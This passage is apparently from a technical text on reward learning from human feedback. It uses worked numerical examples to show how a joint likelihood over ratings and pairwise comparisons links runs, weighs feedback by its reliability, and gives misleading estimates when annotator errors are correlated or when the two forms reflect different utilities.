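Suppose the staff have compared run A with C and run E with F many times, but have never compared runs across the two pairs. The true returns are 6 for A, 1 for C, −4 for E and −9 for F. The comparisons show a gap of 5 in each pair, but E could still be as good as A. Then someone rates E "bad". With cut points at 2 and 5.5, this rating has a probability of 0.998 if E's return is −4 and 0.02 if it is 6, so −4 becomes about 55 times as likely as 6. The learner also lowers its estimate for F, because the comparisons place F 5 points below E. With ratings alone, the staff would probably rate both E and F "bad", and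 the learner would not know which was better.

For language models, ratings can link responses to different prompts in the same way.

The joint likelihood also gives more weight to the more reliable form of feedback. Suppose two runs have nearly equal returns, the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of 3, and the noise in a comparer's perceived gap has a standard deviation of 1. One hundred ratings of each run estimate the gap with a variance of 0.18, and 100 comparisons estimate it with a variance of about 0.016. The joint likelihood reduces the variance to about 0.014. Averaging the two separate estimates gives a variance of 0.049, which is worse than using the comparisons alone.

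This may help explain why Metz and colleagues got mixed results when they combined their six types of feedback. They trained a separate reward model on each type, put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them. The average matched the best single type in the HalfCheetah environment, but did no better than the typical single type in Walker2d. In earlier trials on HalfCheetah, every pair of types that left out corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either type alone. A second version gave more weight to models whose predictions were less uncertain, but a prediction can have low uncertainty and still be wrong if the model's feedback has a consistent bias.

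Tucker and colleagues took their noise levels from earlier studies. Wilde and colleagues had three people answer both slider and choice questions, fitted one reward function per person to all 20 answers, and picked the noise level that best predicted ten further slider answers. Fitting both kinds of answers together is a small example of a joint likelihood, though both kinds were relative feedback.

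Another strong assumption is that an annotator's errors in ratings and comparisons are independent. If an annotator misreads a response, rates it too highly and then prefers it in a comparison, the joint likelihood counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. This could easily happen in data like HelpSteer2, where the same people gave both ratings and comparisons in one sitting.

### When the two forms reflect different utilities

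A joint likelihood can also fail when people weigh qualities differently in the two forms. Take the two answers about a medicine, one that neatly lists five side effects and one that lists ten but contains a spelling mistake. Suppose people who see one answer at a time rate the neat one 1 point higher on average, while people who compare the answers perceive the complete one as 1 point better. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both forms. The joint estimate then depends on how many answers of each kind the developer bought:

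| Ratings of each answer | Comparisons | Estimated lead of the neat answer |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | **100** | −0.04 |
| **200** | **100** | 0.27 |
| **100** | **200** | −0.34 |

The standard error is below 0.1 in every row, so the learner's estimate of the gap is precise, but neither group of people would recognise that gap. When the groups are the same size, the two answers get about the same estimated reward.

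Fitting the two forms separately would reveal the problem. With 100 ratings of each answer and 100 comparisons, the estimates are 1 and −1, each with a standard error of about 0.15, so the difference is far too large to be noise. This check works only if both forms cover the same or similar items.

The learner could then treat ratings as reflecting r plus one bias and comparisons as reflecting r plus another. This fits the feedback well but doesn't determine r. The neat answer could truly be 1 point better, with a bias of −2 in the comparisons, or 1 point worse, with a bias of +2 in the ratings. Choosing between these explanations requires other evidence, such as a pharmacist's view of how much the five missing side effects matter.
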